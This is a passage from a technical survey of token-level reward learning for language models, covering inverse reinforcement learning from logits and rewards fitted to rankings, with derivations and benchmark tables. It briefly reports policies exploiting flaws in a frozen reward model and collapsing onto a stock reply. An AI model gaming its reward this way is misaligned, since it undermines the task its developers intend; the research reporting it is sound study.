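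The best evidence that the reward model learned something reusable comes from experiments with the checker removed from the policy's reward. Training the 3B model on the learned reward alone raised its score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 13.6 points, though the checker may still have sorted the answers for the reward model. Wu and colleagues also froze the reward model and used it to train a fresh copy of the 4B model on a different set of maths problems. This worked about as well as training with the checker, but they had to add a separate reward for correct formatting to stop the policy from exploiting flaws in the frozen reward model.

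The frozen scorer also picked the best of several answers to AIME problems more accurately than a majority vote did. Early in training, the learned reward produced progress on problems that the 4B model had initially failed, while the checker's reward produced almost none. A learned reward has the clearest advantage on such problems, because a checker that marks every attempt wrong gives the policy nothing to learn from.

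## Reading a reward out of a model trained to imitate: Hao et al. (2022) and later work

Shi et al. and rePIRL both train a reward network alongside the policy. Hao et al. (2022) showed that ordinary next-token training can replace that network. Under one assumption about how experts choose their words, a model that has learned to imitate them contains an estimate of their reward, and one subtraction per token extracts it.

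### From logits to rewards

After each prefix $s$, a language model computes a score $f(s,a)$, called a logit, for every possible next token $a$. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp f(s,a')} .$$

Hao and colleagues assume that the expert chooses tokens by the same formula, with action values $q(s,a)$ in place of the logits. Such an expert usually picks a token with a high value but sometimes picks a worse one. IRL then looks for the action values that make the demonstrations most probable. The probability of one demonstration is

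$$P = \mu(s_1)\prod_t \pi_q(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $\mu$ is the probability of the prompt and $T$ is the probability that a token leads to a given next prefix. In text $T$ is always 1, and $\mu$ does not depend on $q$. The logarithm of $P$ is therefore $\sum_t \log \pi_q(a_t \mid s_t)$ plus a constant, which is exactly what next-token training maximises. So the trained model's logits are a maximum-likelihood estimate of the expert's action values.

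The step from values to rewards uses the Bellman optimality equation, in which the value of a token is its immediate reward plus the value of the best choice at the next step. Rearranging it gives

$$r(s,a) = f(s,a) - \max_{a'} f(s+a,\, a') .$$

The reward for a token is its logit minus the largest logit at the next step. Nothing follows the last token, so its reward is its logit.

Deterministic transitions matter most in this second step. The likelihood argument would still hold with random transitions, because the factors $T$ do not contain $q$ and would remain constants. But the Bellman equation would then include an average over all possible next prefixes, weighted by their probabilities. For a model that queries a search engine, computing that average requires knowing how likely each possible page of results is. When the model only appends tokens, each token leads to only one next prefix,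 and the frozen model can compute the logits for that prefix directly.

Adding the same constant $c_s$ to every logit after a prefix $s$ doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so next-token training doesn't determine these constants. But they change the reward at each step by $c_s - c_{s+a}$. This is potential-based shaping, which only shifts the baseline, so the constants don't change the average gradient. Badly chosen constants can still make training noisier.

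### Two tokens with invented logits

Suppose the prompt is "The food was" and every answer has two tokens. The imitator's logits are 2.0 for "not" and 1.6 for "very". After "not", they are 1.0 for "bad" and 0.8 for "great". After "very", they are 3.0 for "good" and 0 for "bad".

The reward for "not" is $2.0 - 1.0 = 1.0$, and the reward for "bad" after it is 1.0, for a total of 2.0. The reward for "very" is $1.6 - 3.0 = -1.4$, and the reward for "good" after it is 3.0, for a total of 1.6. The table lists all four answers. Its last column uses a different function, explained below, in place of the maximum.

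| Answer | Probability under the imitator | Total reward with the maximum | Total reward with the soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.33 | 2.0 | 1.40 |
| not great | 0.27 | 1.8 | 1.20 |
| very good | 0.38 | 1.6 | 1.55 |
| very bad | 0.02 | −1.4 | −1.45 |

Adding 10 to both logits after "not" leaves the model's probabilities the same, but the reward for "not" falls from 1 to −9 and the reward for "bad" rises from 1 to 11. The total is still 2. Unless something fixes the constants, we can't tell from the individual rewards which word deserves the credit.

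Hao and colleagues also prove that the error in any token's reward is at most twice the largest error in the action values. This bound has the same gap, because a model can match the expert's probabilities exactly and still have action values off by any constant.

### A softmax writer and a hard maximum

With the maximum, "not bad" has the highest total reward, even though the imitator writes "very good" more often. This happens because the softmax describes a writer who sometimes chooses worse tokens, while the Bellman equation values each token as if every later choice will be the best one.

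The two assumptions can coexist, since a noisy writer might judge each word by the best text that could follow it. The rival model in the taxi study worked this way. For a maximum-entropy writer, the soft value replaces the maximum, and the reward becomes

$$r_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = f(s,a) - \log \sum_{a'} \exp f(s+a,\, a') .$$

The version with the maximum exceeds this one by $-\log p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the imitator's most likely token at the next step. In the example, the difference is 0.60 after "not", where the imitator's next-token prediction is uncertain, and 0.05 after "very", where it is nearly certain. In effect, the maximum adds a bonus for choosing tokens that leave the next token uncertain.

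Adding up the rewards for a whole text shows what a perfect learner would do with them:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) = f(s_1,a_1) + \sum_{t=2}^{T}\Bigl(f(s_t,a_t) - \max_{a'} f(s_t,a')\Bigr).$$

Each term in the second sum is zero if the token is the imitator's most probable one and negative otherwise. The total is therefore highest for the text produced by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. A learner that maximised this reward exactly would reproduce that text, which the imitator can already generate without any reinforcement learning.

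The soft version leads to a different text. Its total reward is the log-probability of the whole text plus a constant for the prompt, so the best answer is the single most probable text, "very good" in the example. If the learner also receives the matching entropy bonus, the optimum is the imitator itself, with its original probabilities. Hao and colleagues note the connection to entropy-regularised learning and leave that extension for later work.

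### The 2022 experiments

Hao and colleagues tested the reward on dialogue and paraphrasing with T5-Base, a small model even at the time. For dialogue, they fine-tuned the model on 60,000 pairs of remarks and replies from DailyDialog, then ran reinforcement learning on a million remarks, without replies, from the OpenSubtitles dataset of film subtitles. For paraphrasing, they fine-tuned on 124,000 pairs of equivalent questions from Quora, then ran reinforcement learning on 510,000 further sentences without paraphrases.

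The closest competitor was a reward network trained by regression to predict a text's BLEU score. It used the same reinforcement-learning procedure, so only the reward differed. Another baseline, self-training, continued next-token training on the model's own outputs. The paraphrase score, iBLEU, takes 90% of the BLEU score against the reference and subtracts 10% of the overlap with the input to penalise copying.

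| Method | Dialogue, BLEU2 | Dialogue, BLEU4 | Paraphrase, iBLEU4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned T5-Base | 8.96 | 3.69 | 23.27 |
| Self-training | 9.10 | 3.73 | 23.44 |
| Reward from BLEU regression | 10.34 | 4.18 | 23.27 |
| Reward from logits | 11.02 | 4.30 | 23.78 |
| Reward from logits, all paid at the end | 9.75 | 3.99 | 23.63 |

On dialogue, the reward from logits beat the regression reward by 0.68 points of BLEU2 (a relative gain of 6.6%) and 0.12 points of BLEU4 (2.9%). On paraphrases, the gain was 0.51 points of iBLEU (2.2%). The regression reward scored lower even though it was trained to predict the measure used for evaluation. But the gains are small, and the table gives one score per method with no spread across runs. Word overlap is also a poor measure of a dialogue reply, since many good replies share no words with the reference.

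The last row tests timing directly by moving each text's total reward to the final token, which lowers the dialogue BLEU2 score by 1.27 points. Hao and colleagues see this as evidence of meaningful credit assignment. However, their learner uses full returns, so any way of dividing the same total among the tokens gives the same average gradient. The token rewards probably helped by reducing noise, which they could do without identifying the words that made a reply good.

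The improvement over the fine-tuned model is harder to explain. The dialogue experiments used greedy decoding, and the exact optimum of the reward is the fine-tuned model's own greedy reply. If we ignore a cap on extreme rewards, a perfect learner would have stayed at 8.96. The gain to 11.02 must therefore arise before the learner reaches the optimum. One possibility is that the returns come from sampled replies, so early training favours tokens after which the sampling model is unlikely to go badly wrong, but none of the experiments test this.

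Training was also fragile. Hao and colleagues sampled replies from an older copy of the policy, which they refreshed every 5,000 updates. When they refreshed it after every update, most replies eventually ended with "I'll have to think about it." They attribute this to a lack of exploration, which seems right because the reward's true optimum would have been the imitator's ordinary replies.

### Training the constants as well

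Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the imitation training itself. They started from IQ-Learn, a method that Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, which does IRL by learning action values directly. For text they rewrote its loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Bigl[\lambda\bigl(v(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\, v(s')\bigr)^2 - \log \pi(a \mid s)\Bigr],$$

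where $s'$ is the next prefix, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards and $v(s)$ is the soft value computed from the logits. The last term is the ordinary next-token loss. The expression inside the square is, up to scale, the reward that the logits imply, so the first term penalises large implied rewards on expert tokens. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives back ordinary training.

The penalty affects the constants that next-token training leaves free. It discourages a large shift in the logits after one prefix, which would produce large rewards of opposite sign on either side of that prefix. Wulfmeier and colleagues observe that, because these constants are free, a pretrained model's values can start out arbitrarily wrong, and training then has to find the right offsets.

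They tested the method on T5 and PaLM 2 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, and found small gains in task performance and larger gains in variety. On English-to-German translation, among the settings trained only on the dataset, the one with the best validation score reached a test BLEU of 34.63, compared with 32.34 for next-token training. On the smallest subsets of a news-summary dataset, next-token training overfitted and its scores fell over time, while the penalised version's scores held steady. They also compared the methods on PaLM 2 models over a range of sampling temperatures, which addresses Caccia and colleagues' criticism of earlier text generators. The new method did better at low temperatures, though next-token training matched it on part of the trade-off between accuracy and variety where accuracy was lower.

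The version that trains only on existing demonstrations was slightly slower than next-token training, with an update of the smallest T5 model taking 196 milliseconds instead of 189. A second version also trained on the model's own samples, which took longer to generate than the update itself. The samples added variety but little accuracy. A toy navigation task suggests this is because a language model can't take back a token. Training the agent on its own attempts raised its success rate by over 11% when it could return to the path after a mistake, but made much less difference when it couldn't.

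Wulfmeier and colleagues tested whether the extracted rewards track text quality. They added up the token rewards for each generated text and computed the rank correlation between these totals and standard task scores, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Task and measure | IQ-Learn with the model's own samples | Next-token training |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
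| Translation, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| School maths, correct answer | 0.17 | 0.04 at best |

This is evidence against the idea that any imitator contains a usable reward, but the test puts next-token training at a disadvantage. It covers texts for the whole validation set, and each text's total includes the soft value of the prompt, which next-token training leaves arbitrary. An imitator could therefore rank the answers to every prompt correctly and still show no correlation across prompts. Comparing answers to the same prompt would have avoided this problem. The better results also depend on the model's own samples, which Wulfmeier and colleagues found important for consistent correlations. Those samples provide examples of non-expert text, which an ordinary imitator is never trained on.

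### The claim that every language model contains a reward model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim in *Generalist Reward Models*, arguing that any model trained by next-token prediction contains a general reward model, which they call the endogenous reward. Their formula is the soft version above, multiplied by a temperature $\alpha$. Their central proposition is that the logits solve a version of the IQ-Learn objective that has no penalty. The proof resembles the one from 2022 but uses the soft value instead of the maximum.

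Their first theorem bounds the error in predicting which of two responses of length $H$ is preferred. The probability predicted from the model's reward differs from the true probability by at most $\alpha H \varepsilon / 2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference, over all tokens and prefixes, between the expert's log-probabilities and the model's. For a response of 1,000 tokens with $\alpha = 1$, the bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.002. Real models will have much larger errors on rare tokens, so the theorem guarantees very little in practice.

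The second theorem bounds how far two policies may fall short of the expert. The bound grows with $H^2\varepsilon$ for the imitator and with $H\varepsilon$ for the policy that maximises the endogenous reward. The imitator's bound grows with the square of $H$ because an early slip takes it to unfamiliar prefixes, where it makes further mistakes. Li, Xu and colleagues take this as proof that reinforcement learning improves on imitation, but a smaller upper bound doesn't show that the actual shortfall is smaller.

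Under the maximum-entropy assumption, even the expert often writes texts that are not the best, so a policy that always writes the most probable text earns more than the expert. When the imitator is perfect ($\varepsilon = 0$), this gain comes entirely from removing the randomness.

In the experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored pairs of responses from RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better response. It picked correctly 70.2% of the time on average, against 70.1% for the best of four trained reward models and 64.6% when the same Qwen model answered yes or no to whether a response was good. Matching the best trained reward model is impressive for a method with no reward training. Compared with that model, Qwen was much better on chat (84.7% against 69.5%) and somewhat worse on maths, code and safety. However, instruction-tuned models have usually had preference training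 after next-token prediction, so the result may not show what next-token prediction alone provides.

The scoring method also departed from the theory. Li, Xu and colleagues gave earlier tokens more weight, reasoning that they influence later ones. With unequal weights, the soft values no longer cancel, so the arbitrary constants affect the total. For maths training, they gave each token 0.95 times the weight of the one before, which puts about 95% of the total weight on the first 59 tokens. The final answer of a long solution would have almost no effect on the reward.

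Even so, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on this reward raised its average over five maths benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. The largest gain was on Minerva, from 12.1 to 22.8, and the smallest was on AIME 2024, from 19.0 to 20.4. The model may have learned from the reward to begin in a familiar style and stick to it, but it can hardly have learned which answers were right. In the sample that Li, Xu and colleagues print, the original model drifts into writing Python code, while the trained one gives a short, clear solution. A control run with an uninformative reward would have helped to show how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from tidier output.

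### Rewards relative to a half-trained model

Li, Vu and colleagues, whose *Beyond Imitation* supplied the identity linking log-probabilities to rewards, focus on making individual token rewards useful for training. They prove that fine-tuning on demonstrations is equivalent to IQ-Learn with no discounting and no extra regularisation of the reward, so they build their rewards starting from log-probabilities and leave out the soft values.

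Using log-probabilities directly creates a problem with length. They are never positive, so each extra token can only lower the total, and the policy learns to stop early. Wulfmeier and colleagues had similar trouble with an adversarial imitation method, in which negative rewards could teach the policy to end at once and positive ones often drove it to the maximum length. (The 2022 reward mostly avoids this, because the imitator's favourite token costs nothing after the first step.)

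The solution in *Beyond Imitation* is to subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fully fine-tuned model. A token has a positive reward if it became more likely in the second half of training. If its probability after some prefix rose from 0.2 to 0.3, its reward is $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$. A later section covers similar ratios between models trained on preferences.

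A second theorem in the paper bounds the error of a learned reward by the difference between the policy's behaviour and the expert's, which is meant to show that the reward is at least as stable as the policy. But the theorem requires a strongly convex penalty on rewards, while the equivalence with fine-tuning assumes no extra penalty. The proof also implies that the true reward is the one with the smallest penalty, which for a squared penalty is zero everywhere. The theorem therefore lends little support to rewards taken from a fine-tuned model.

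The experiments are more convincing. Li, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, and then applied reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They used GPT-4o to compare the resulting models' answers with those of the fine-tuned models on three sets of instructions. The models trained with reinforcement learning won between 55.2% and 66.8% of the comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. The table shows each variant's range across the four models and three test sets.

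| Reward | Win rate against the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Full method | 55.2% to 66.8% |
| Same total, paid at the last token | 46.6% to 65.6% |
| Log-probability plus soft-value terms | 51.8% to 63.5% |
| Log-probability only | 40.3% to 50.6% |

Giving the reward at each token worked better than giving it at the end in every comparison. The advantage was 0.6 to 5.8 points for three of the models. For Mistral-7B it was more than 10 points on all three test sets, because the version with a single final reward did worse than the fine-tuned model it started from.

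Log-probability alone did badly, as expected given the length problem. The variant with the soft-value terms scored 8 to 14 points higher. This is puzzling because, by the formula given, the two variants differ only by shaping, which should not change the average gradient. Either noise in training matters a great deal or the variants differed in some other way.

Li, Vu and colleagues also looked at how the reward varies across tokens. They took a correct solution to a question about overtime pay and changed one step, so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The reward was low at the wrong digit and changed little for most other tokens. Credit assignment needs this kind of behaviour, but this is a single hand-edited example. A test on many solutions with known errors would show how often the reward picks out the error.

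### Whether the reward can add anything

A natural objection to all this work is that a reward computed from an imitator can't contain information that its training data lacked. If the demonstrations never showed that a claim was false, we can't learn that from the logits.

This is correct as a statement about information, and Li, Xu and colleagues concede part of it. They argue that the process works only once, because the improved policy is already optimal for the reward a second round would extract from it. They also warn that a model may reward itself for outputs that fit its learned patterns but are false or harmful. Suppose experts answer a question wrongly 60% of the time, always with the same mistake. A good imitator repeats the mistake 60% of the time, and a policy trained to maximise the imitator's reward may repeat it every time. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest occasional corrections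 from people or rule-based checks, which would bring in new information.

But a model may not make full use of the information it has. Hao and colleagues point to exposure bias, which arises because next-token training only has the model continue prefixes that people wrote, while in use it has to continue its own. Reinforcement learning trains it on its own prefixes, and on new prompts that have no demonstrations. This is much the same argument as in the theorem on compounding errors. However, the reward on those unfamiliar prefixes comes from the same imitator, whose logits are least reliable there.

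*Beyond Imitation* gives the most direct evidence that training on a reward read out of an imitator can improve the model, since Li, Vu and colleagues added neither prompts nor demonstrations. Less random sampling doesn't seem to explain the gain, because on one test set their policy beat the fine-tuned model at each temperature they tried. Their reward also has a different optimum from the imitator's most probable text. It favours whatever became more likely in the second half of fine-tuning, so training on it pushes the model further in the direction it was already moving. That can help when fine-tuning stopped too early, but if the second half also made some bad outputs more likely, the reward will reinforce those too.

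## Fitting token rewards to rankings of whole texts: Yang et al. (2023)

Demonstrations show what experts write but include no worse texts for comparison. A ranking includes both better and worse texts. In *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) learn token rewards from rankings alone. Their network scores every token, and a fixed formula combines the token scores into one score for the text. Training adjusts the network until the text scores reproduce the given ranking.

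Fitting rewards to rankings also avoids the sum over every possible text that Shi et al. had to approximate with weighted samples, because the probability of a ranking involves only the texts in it.

### From token scores to a ranking

The reward network $r_\phi(s_t,a_t)$ reads a prefix and the next token and outputs a number between 0 and 1. An aggregation function $f$ turns these numbers into a score for the whole text:

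$$e_\phi(y) = f\bigl(r_\phi(s_1,a_1), \ldots, r_\phi(s_T,a_T)\bigr).$$

The traditional choice for $f$ is the sum. For a preferred text $y^W$ and a rejected text $y^L$, the loss is $-\log P(y^W \succ y^L)$, where $P$ is the Bradley-Terry probability computed from these scores instead of a single hidden quality for each text.

To use more than two texts at once, Yang and colleagues turn to the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The first choice picks the best of all $K$ texts, the second picks the best of the rest, and so on:

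$$P(y_1 \succ \cdots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp e_\phi(y_k)}{\sum_{i=k}^{K} \exp e_\phi(y_i)} .$$

If three texts score 2, 1 and 0, the best one comes first with probability 0.67, and the second then ranks above the third with probability 0.73, so the whole ranking has probability 0.49. With two texts, the formula reduces to the pairwise one.

The token rewards affect the loss only through the text scores, so a preference for "The food was not bad" doesn't determine how to split the reward between "not" and "bad", just as the classifier's score didn't. When the text score is the sum of the token rewards, the loss has the same derivative with respect to every token reward in the preferred text, so the gradient doesn't distinguish between the two words. If two answers begin with the same words, the rewards for those words are identical and cancel, so the comparison provides no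 information about them.

Any difference in credit between tokens must therefore come from the network. The same parameters score every token in every text, so a token that appears mostly in preferred texts tends to get a high reward, while the updates for a token that appears equally often in preferred and rejected texts roughly cancel. With enough varied rankings, the network can learn which words make texts better, but it also rewards words that merely tend to appear in good texts.

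The network scores each token from the prefix alone, so it can't lower the reward for "not" based on the words that follow. Each reward also lies between 0 and 1, so when $f$ is the sum, one token can't account for a large difference in score between two texts.

### Length and the aggregation function

When rewards are positive, longer texts tend to have larger sums. Yang and colleagues give the example of a 5-token text and a 15-token text in which every token has a reward of 1. The sums are 5 and 15, so under Bradley-Terry the longer text has a 99.995% chance of being preferred, even though its tokens are no better. The network can learn to correct this by lowering the rewards in long texts, but the token rewards then partly reflect length instead of quality.

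The average avoids this problem. With $C$ for the mean length of the texts in the ranking, it is

$$e_{\text{avg}}(y) = \frac{C}{T}\sum_{t} r_\phi(s_t,a_t) .$$

The factor $C$ keeps the scores on a similar scale to the sum. The soft maximum gives more weight to the best tokens:

$$e_{\max}(y) = C\,\beta \log \sum_t \exp\bigl(r_\phi(s_t,a_t)/\beta\bigr).$$

The soft minimum has the same formula with $-\beta$ in place of $\beta$, and gives more weight to the tokens with the lowest rewards. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the soft maximum approaches $C$ times the largest token reward, and the soft minimum approaches $C$ times the smallest. Yang and colleagues expected the soft maximum to suit tasks in which one key word can make a text succeed, and the soft minimum to suit tasks in which the whole text needs to be good.

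Their experiments used $\beta = 2$, which is far from those limits. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\exp(r/2)$ lies between 1 and 1.65, so the highest-reward token has at most 1.65 times the influence of the lowest-reward one. Length also still matters, because both formulas add up one term per token. The table applies all four functions to the example above.

| Aggregation function | 5 tokens, each with reward 1 | 15 tokens, each with reward 1 |
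|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 15 |
| Average | 10 | 10 |
| Soft maximum, $\beta = 2$ | 42.2 | 64.2 |
| Soft minimum, $\beta = 2$ | −22.2 | −44.2 |

The soft maximum favours the longer text, and the soft minimum favours the shorter one. If one text is more than 1.65 times as long as another, it always has the lower soft minimum, whatever rewards the network assigns. Yang and colleagues describe the soft minimum as unaffected by length, but their formula does depend on it. Dividing the sum inside the logarithm by $T$ would remove this dependence.

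The average has weaknesses too. Adding a correct but ordinary sentence to an excellent summary lowers its average, even if readers would want that sentence. Adding the same constant to every token reward changes every text's average by the same amount, so the rankings can't determine that constant. If the policy later maximises the sum of these rewards, the constant becomes a bonus or penalty for every extra token.

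### Two ways to train the policy

When there are no reference texts to copy, Yang and colleagues update the policy with the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[r_\phi(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\bigr] + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta H\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $t$ is a random position in the text and the last term is an entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$. The multiplier on each token is its immediate reward, with no contribution from later ones. Yang and colleagues reason that a text whose tokens all have high rewards will also have a high total.

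The division of credit therefore matters much more here than for learners that use full returns, which get the same average gradient from every split that adds up to the same return. If the network gives a low reward to "not" and most of the credit to the "bad" that follows, the policy will learn to avoid "not" and will rarely produce "not bad".

When reference texts are available, the policy trains on them by weighted next-token prediction. The weight of each token is its share of the text's total reward,

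$$w_t = \frac{r_\phi(s_t,a_t)}{\sum_{t'} r_\phi(s_{t'},a_{t'})} .$$

If the tokens of a four-token reference have rewards of 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, their weights are 0.45, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.10. The policy still learns to copy the reference, but it concentrates on the tokens with high rewards. The weights depend only on the relative rewards within a text, so an error that multiplies all of a text's rewards by the same factor has no effect.

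In both cases, the reward network learns from texts that the policy generated. As the policy improves, it produces texts unlike those in the reward network's training data, and the rewards become less reliable. Yang and colleagues therefore sample new texts, rank them and continue training the reward network at regular intervals. They do this only during the first half of policy training, which in preliminary tests reduced computation by 25% to 30% without much loss of performance.

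### Writing prompts for a classifier

In the first experiment, a language model wrote five-token prompts to help another model, RoBERTa-large, classify texts. The tasks were to classify film reviews (SST-2) and Yelp reviews by sentiment and news stories (AG News) by topic, with 16 training examples per class. An automatic measure ranked the prompts by how far RoBERTa's probability for the right class exceeded its highest probability for a wrong one. The main comparison method, RLPrompt, used the same measure as a single reward for the whole prompt.

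| Method | SST-2 accuracy | Yelp accuracy | AG News accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a person | 82.8 | 83.0 | 76.9 |
| Fine-tuning the classifier | 80.6 | 88.7 | 84.9 |
| RLPrompt | 90.5 | 94.2 | 79.7 |
| Token rewards, average or sum | 92.6 | 94.7 | 82.8 |
| Token rewards, soft minimum | 91.9 | 94.4 | 82.4 |
| Token rewards, soft maximum | 91.2 | 94.8 | 83.3 |

The average and the sum are equivalent here because every prompt has five tokens. Token rewards beat RLPrompt on all three tasks, but the choice of aggregation function made little difference. Yang and colleagues take the soft maximum's lead on Yelp and AG News as support for the key-word idea. That lead is only 0.1 points on Yelp and 0.5 on AG News, while the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts was 0.5 to 1.5 points, and the soft maximum came last of the three functions on SST-2. It also approximated a maximum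 only loosely at $\beta = 2$, so this is a weak test of the idea.

The advantage of token rewards grew with prompt length. On SST-2, as prompts went from 5 to 10 to 20 tokens, RLPrompt's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 75.8% to 65.2%, while accuracy with token rewards fell from 92.6% to 86.0% to 80.9%. We would expect this if a single final reward becomes harder to learn from as texts get longer, although Yang and colleagues concede that RLPrompt might have needed retuning for longer prompts.

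Their own long prompts were full of repetition, and one contained "Movie" seven times in a row. Training on immediate rewards may have contributed to this, because if "Movie" earns a high reward wherever it appears, repeating it looks good at every step. The best short prompts weren't ordinary English either. For example, "guys filmmaker filmmaker rated Grade" reached 94.18% on SST-2.

### Summarising news

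The second experiment trained T5-small, a small model by 2023 standards, to summarise news from the CNN/DailyMail and XSum datasets. The rankings came from Meteor scores, which automatically compare each summary with a reference. The policy was trained on the reference summaries by weighted next-token prediction. The table gives the mean of three ROUGE scores.

| Method | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
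| First three sentences of the article | 31.30 | 9.95 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.23 | 22.06 |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO with Meteor as the reward | 30.07 | 18.65 |
| One learned weight per summary | 31.69 | 22.55 |
| Token weights, soft maximum | 31.77 | 22.85 |
| Token weights, sum | 32.37 | 23.33 |
| Token weights, soft minimum | 32.49 | 23.67 |
| Token weights, average | 32.63 | 23.71 |

The average beat the sum by 0.26 points on one dataset and 0.38 on the other. These margins are small but larger than the variation across three training runs, which supports the concern about length bias. The soft maximum did worst. Yang and colleagues say this is because a few key words don't make a good summary, but the length effect in the soft maximum's formula may also be a cause. The soft minimum nearly matched the average despite its bias towards short texts, perhaps because the weights use only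 relative rewards within each text.

The version with one weight per summary is the most useful comparison for credit assignment because it learns from the same rankings but doesn't distinguish between tokens. Replacing that single weight with token weights added 0.94 points on CNN/DailyMail and 1.16 on XSum. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of their method's gain comes from working at the level of tokens. The XSum results are consistent with this, but on CNN/DailyMail the version with one weight per summary had already improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 2.46 points, more than token weights added. Some of that 2.46-point gain may come from differences in software, since the fine-tuning baseline ran on another group's code.

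Other parts of the method mattered less. Leaving out the retraining of the reward network lowered the scores by only 0.10 and 0.13 points. Retraining helped more on the prompt task, where the initial model could barely do the task. Ranking nine summaries at a time instead of two raised the CNN/DailyMail score from 32.52 to 32.64.

In a human evaluation of the method with the larger T5-base model, twenty people rated summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 5. The method averaged 3.61, above ordinary fine-tuning (2.92) and the best reinforcement-learning baseline (3.29) but below the reference summaries (3.88).

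### Rewards for segments

The 2023 experiments used very small models, and all their rankings came from automatic measures. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, using a large collection of preference datasets and PPO. It also assigned rewards to segments, which are short runs of tokens that form a unit of meaning, instead of to individual tokens.

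Their reason is that many tokens are fragments of words, such as "Brit" or "cod", whose contribution depends on what comes next. A reward network that reads only the prefix has to score these fragments without the tokens that follow. In one of their examples, a token-level network gave high rewards to a few letters within a word and to tokens in a sentence that the model repeated for no reason. The segment-level network gave the repeated sentences consistently low rewards.

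Yin and colleagues start a new segment when the entropy of the fine-tuned model's next-token prediction exceeds a cutoff. After "The Eiffel", for example, a model gives "Tower" a probability close to 1, so "Tower" stays in the same segment as "Eiffel". They used a cutoff of 1.75 for most experiments, which in natural units is the entropy of a choice among about six equally likely tokens. Cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25 gave segments averaging 10 to 22 tokens and worked better than 1.5, which gave shorter segments.

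The reward network scores each segment, and the Bradley-Terry loss uses the average of these rewards as the text's score. PPO then maximises their sum, so a constant that the ranking loss leaves undetermined affects text length. If every segment reward were 0.5 higher, the ranking loss would be the same, but each additional segment would increase the sum by an extra 0.5.

Normalisation fixes the constant. Yin and colleagues found that the mean and spread of segment rewards depend on how far through the answer a segment comes. They therefore fit both as straight-line functions of $\log p$, where $p$ is the segment's relative position, and replace each reward with

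$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{Mean}(p)}{\text{Std}(p)} .$$

A segment that is average for its position now earns zero reward, so adding such segments doesn't change the total. Finally, Yang et al. divide each segment's reward evenly among its tokens.

These details had large effects. The tests below used Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, and AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 instructions. The win rates include a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. The full method won 31.05% of comparisons. It won 19.64% without normalisation and 17.34% with a single mean and standard deviation for all positions. An ordinary whole-text reward won 27.05%, well above both of these segment-reward variants.

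The even split within segments also mattered. This is harder to explain, because assigning each segment's reward to a single token gives every finished text the same total reward as splitting it evenly, so the best policy is the same. Yet this version's answers were 18% longer, and its win rate was only 25.98%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries, it won 39.1% of comparisons, while the full method won 34.0%. Yin and colleagues report that long texts often contained a few very negative segment rewards, and suggest that the zeros on all the other tokens diluted these penalties.

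### Tokens, segments or whole texts

Yin and colleagues compared the three units on three starting models. In January 2025, Yang and colleagues updated their 2023 paper with results for a fourth model, Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, but compared only tokens and whole texts. Each cell gives the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate, then the Arena-Hard win rate.

| Starting model | Before training | Whole-text reward | Token rewards | Segment rewards |
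|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini Instruct | 18.89 / 25.1 | 27.05 / 31.3 | 27.82 / 27.2 | 31.05 / 34.0 |
| Phi3.1-mini, fine-tuned only | 14.93 / 14.5 | 19.39 / 19.5 | 22.48 / 23.2 | 26.19 / 28.5 |
| Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned only | 16.31 / 10.4 | 21.20 / 18.7 | 23.84 / 26.0 | 25.11 / 30.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | – | 40.77 / 36.6 | 45.81 / 49.3 | – |

Token rewards beat whole-text rewards on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard for three of the four models. The gaps were largest for Llama-3.1, at 5.04 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.7 on Arena-Hard, which counts against the idea that tokens are too small to reward usefully. On the fourth model, Phi3-mini, token rewards gained less than a point on AlpacaEval 2 and lost 4.1 on Arena-Hard. Segment rewards did best wherever all three kinds of reward were tested, beating token rewards by 1.3 to 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.4 to 6.8 on Arena-Hard.

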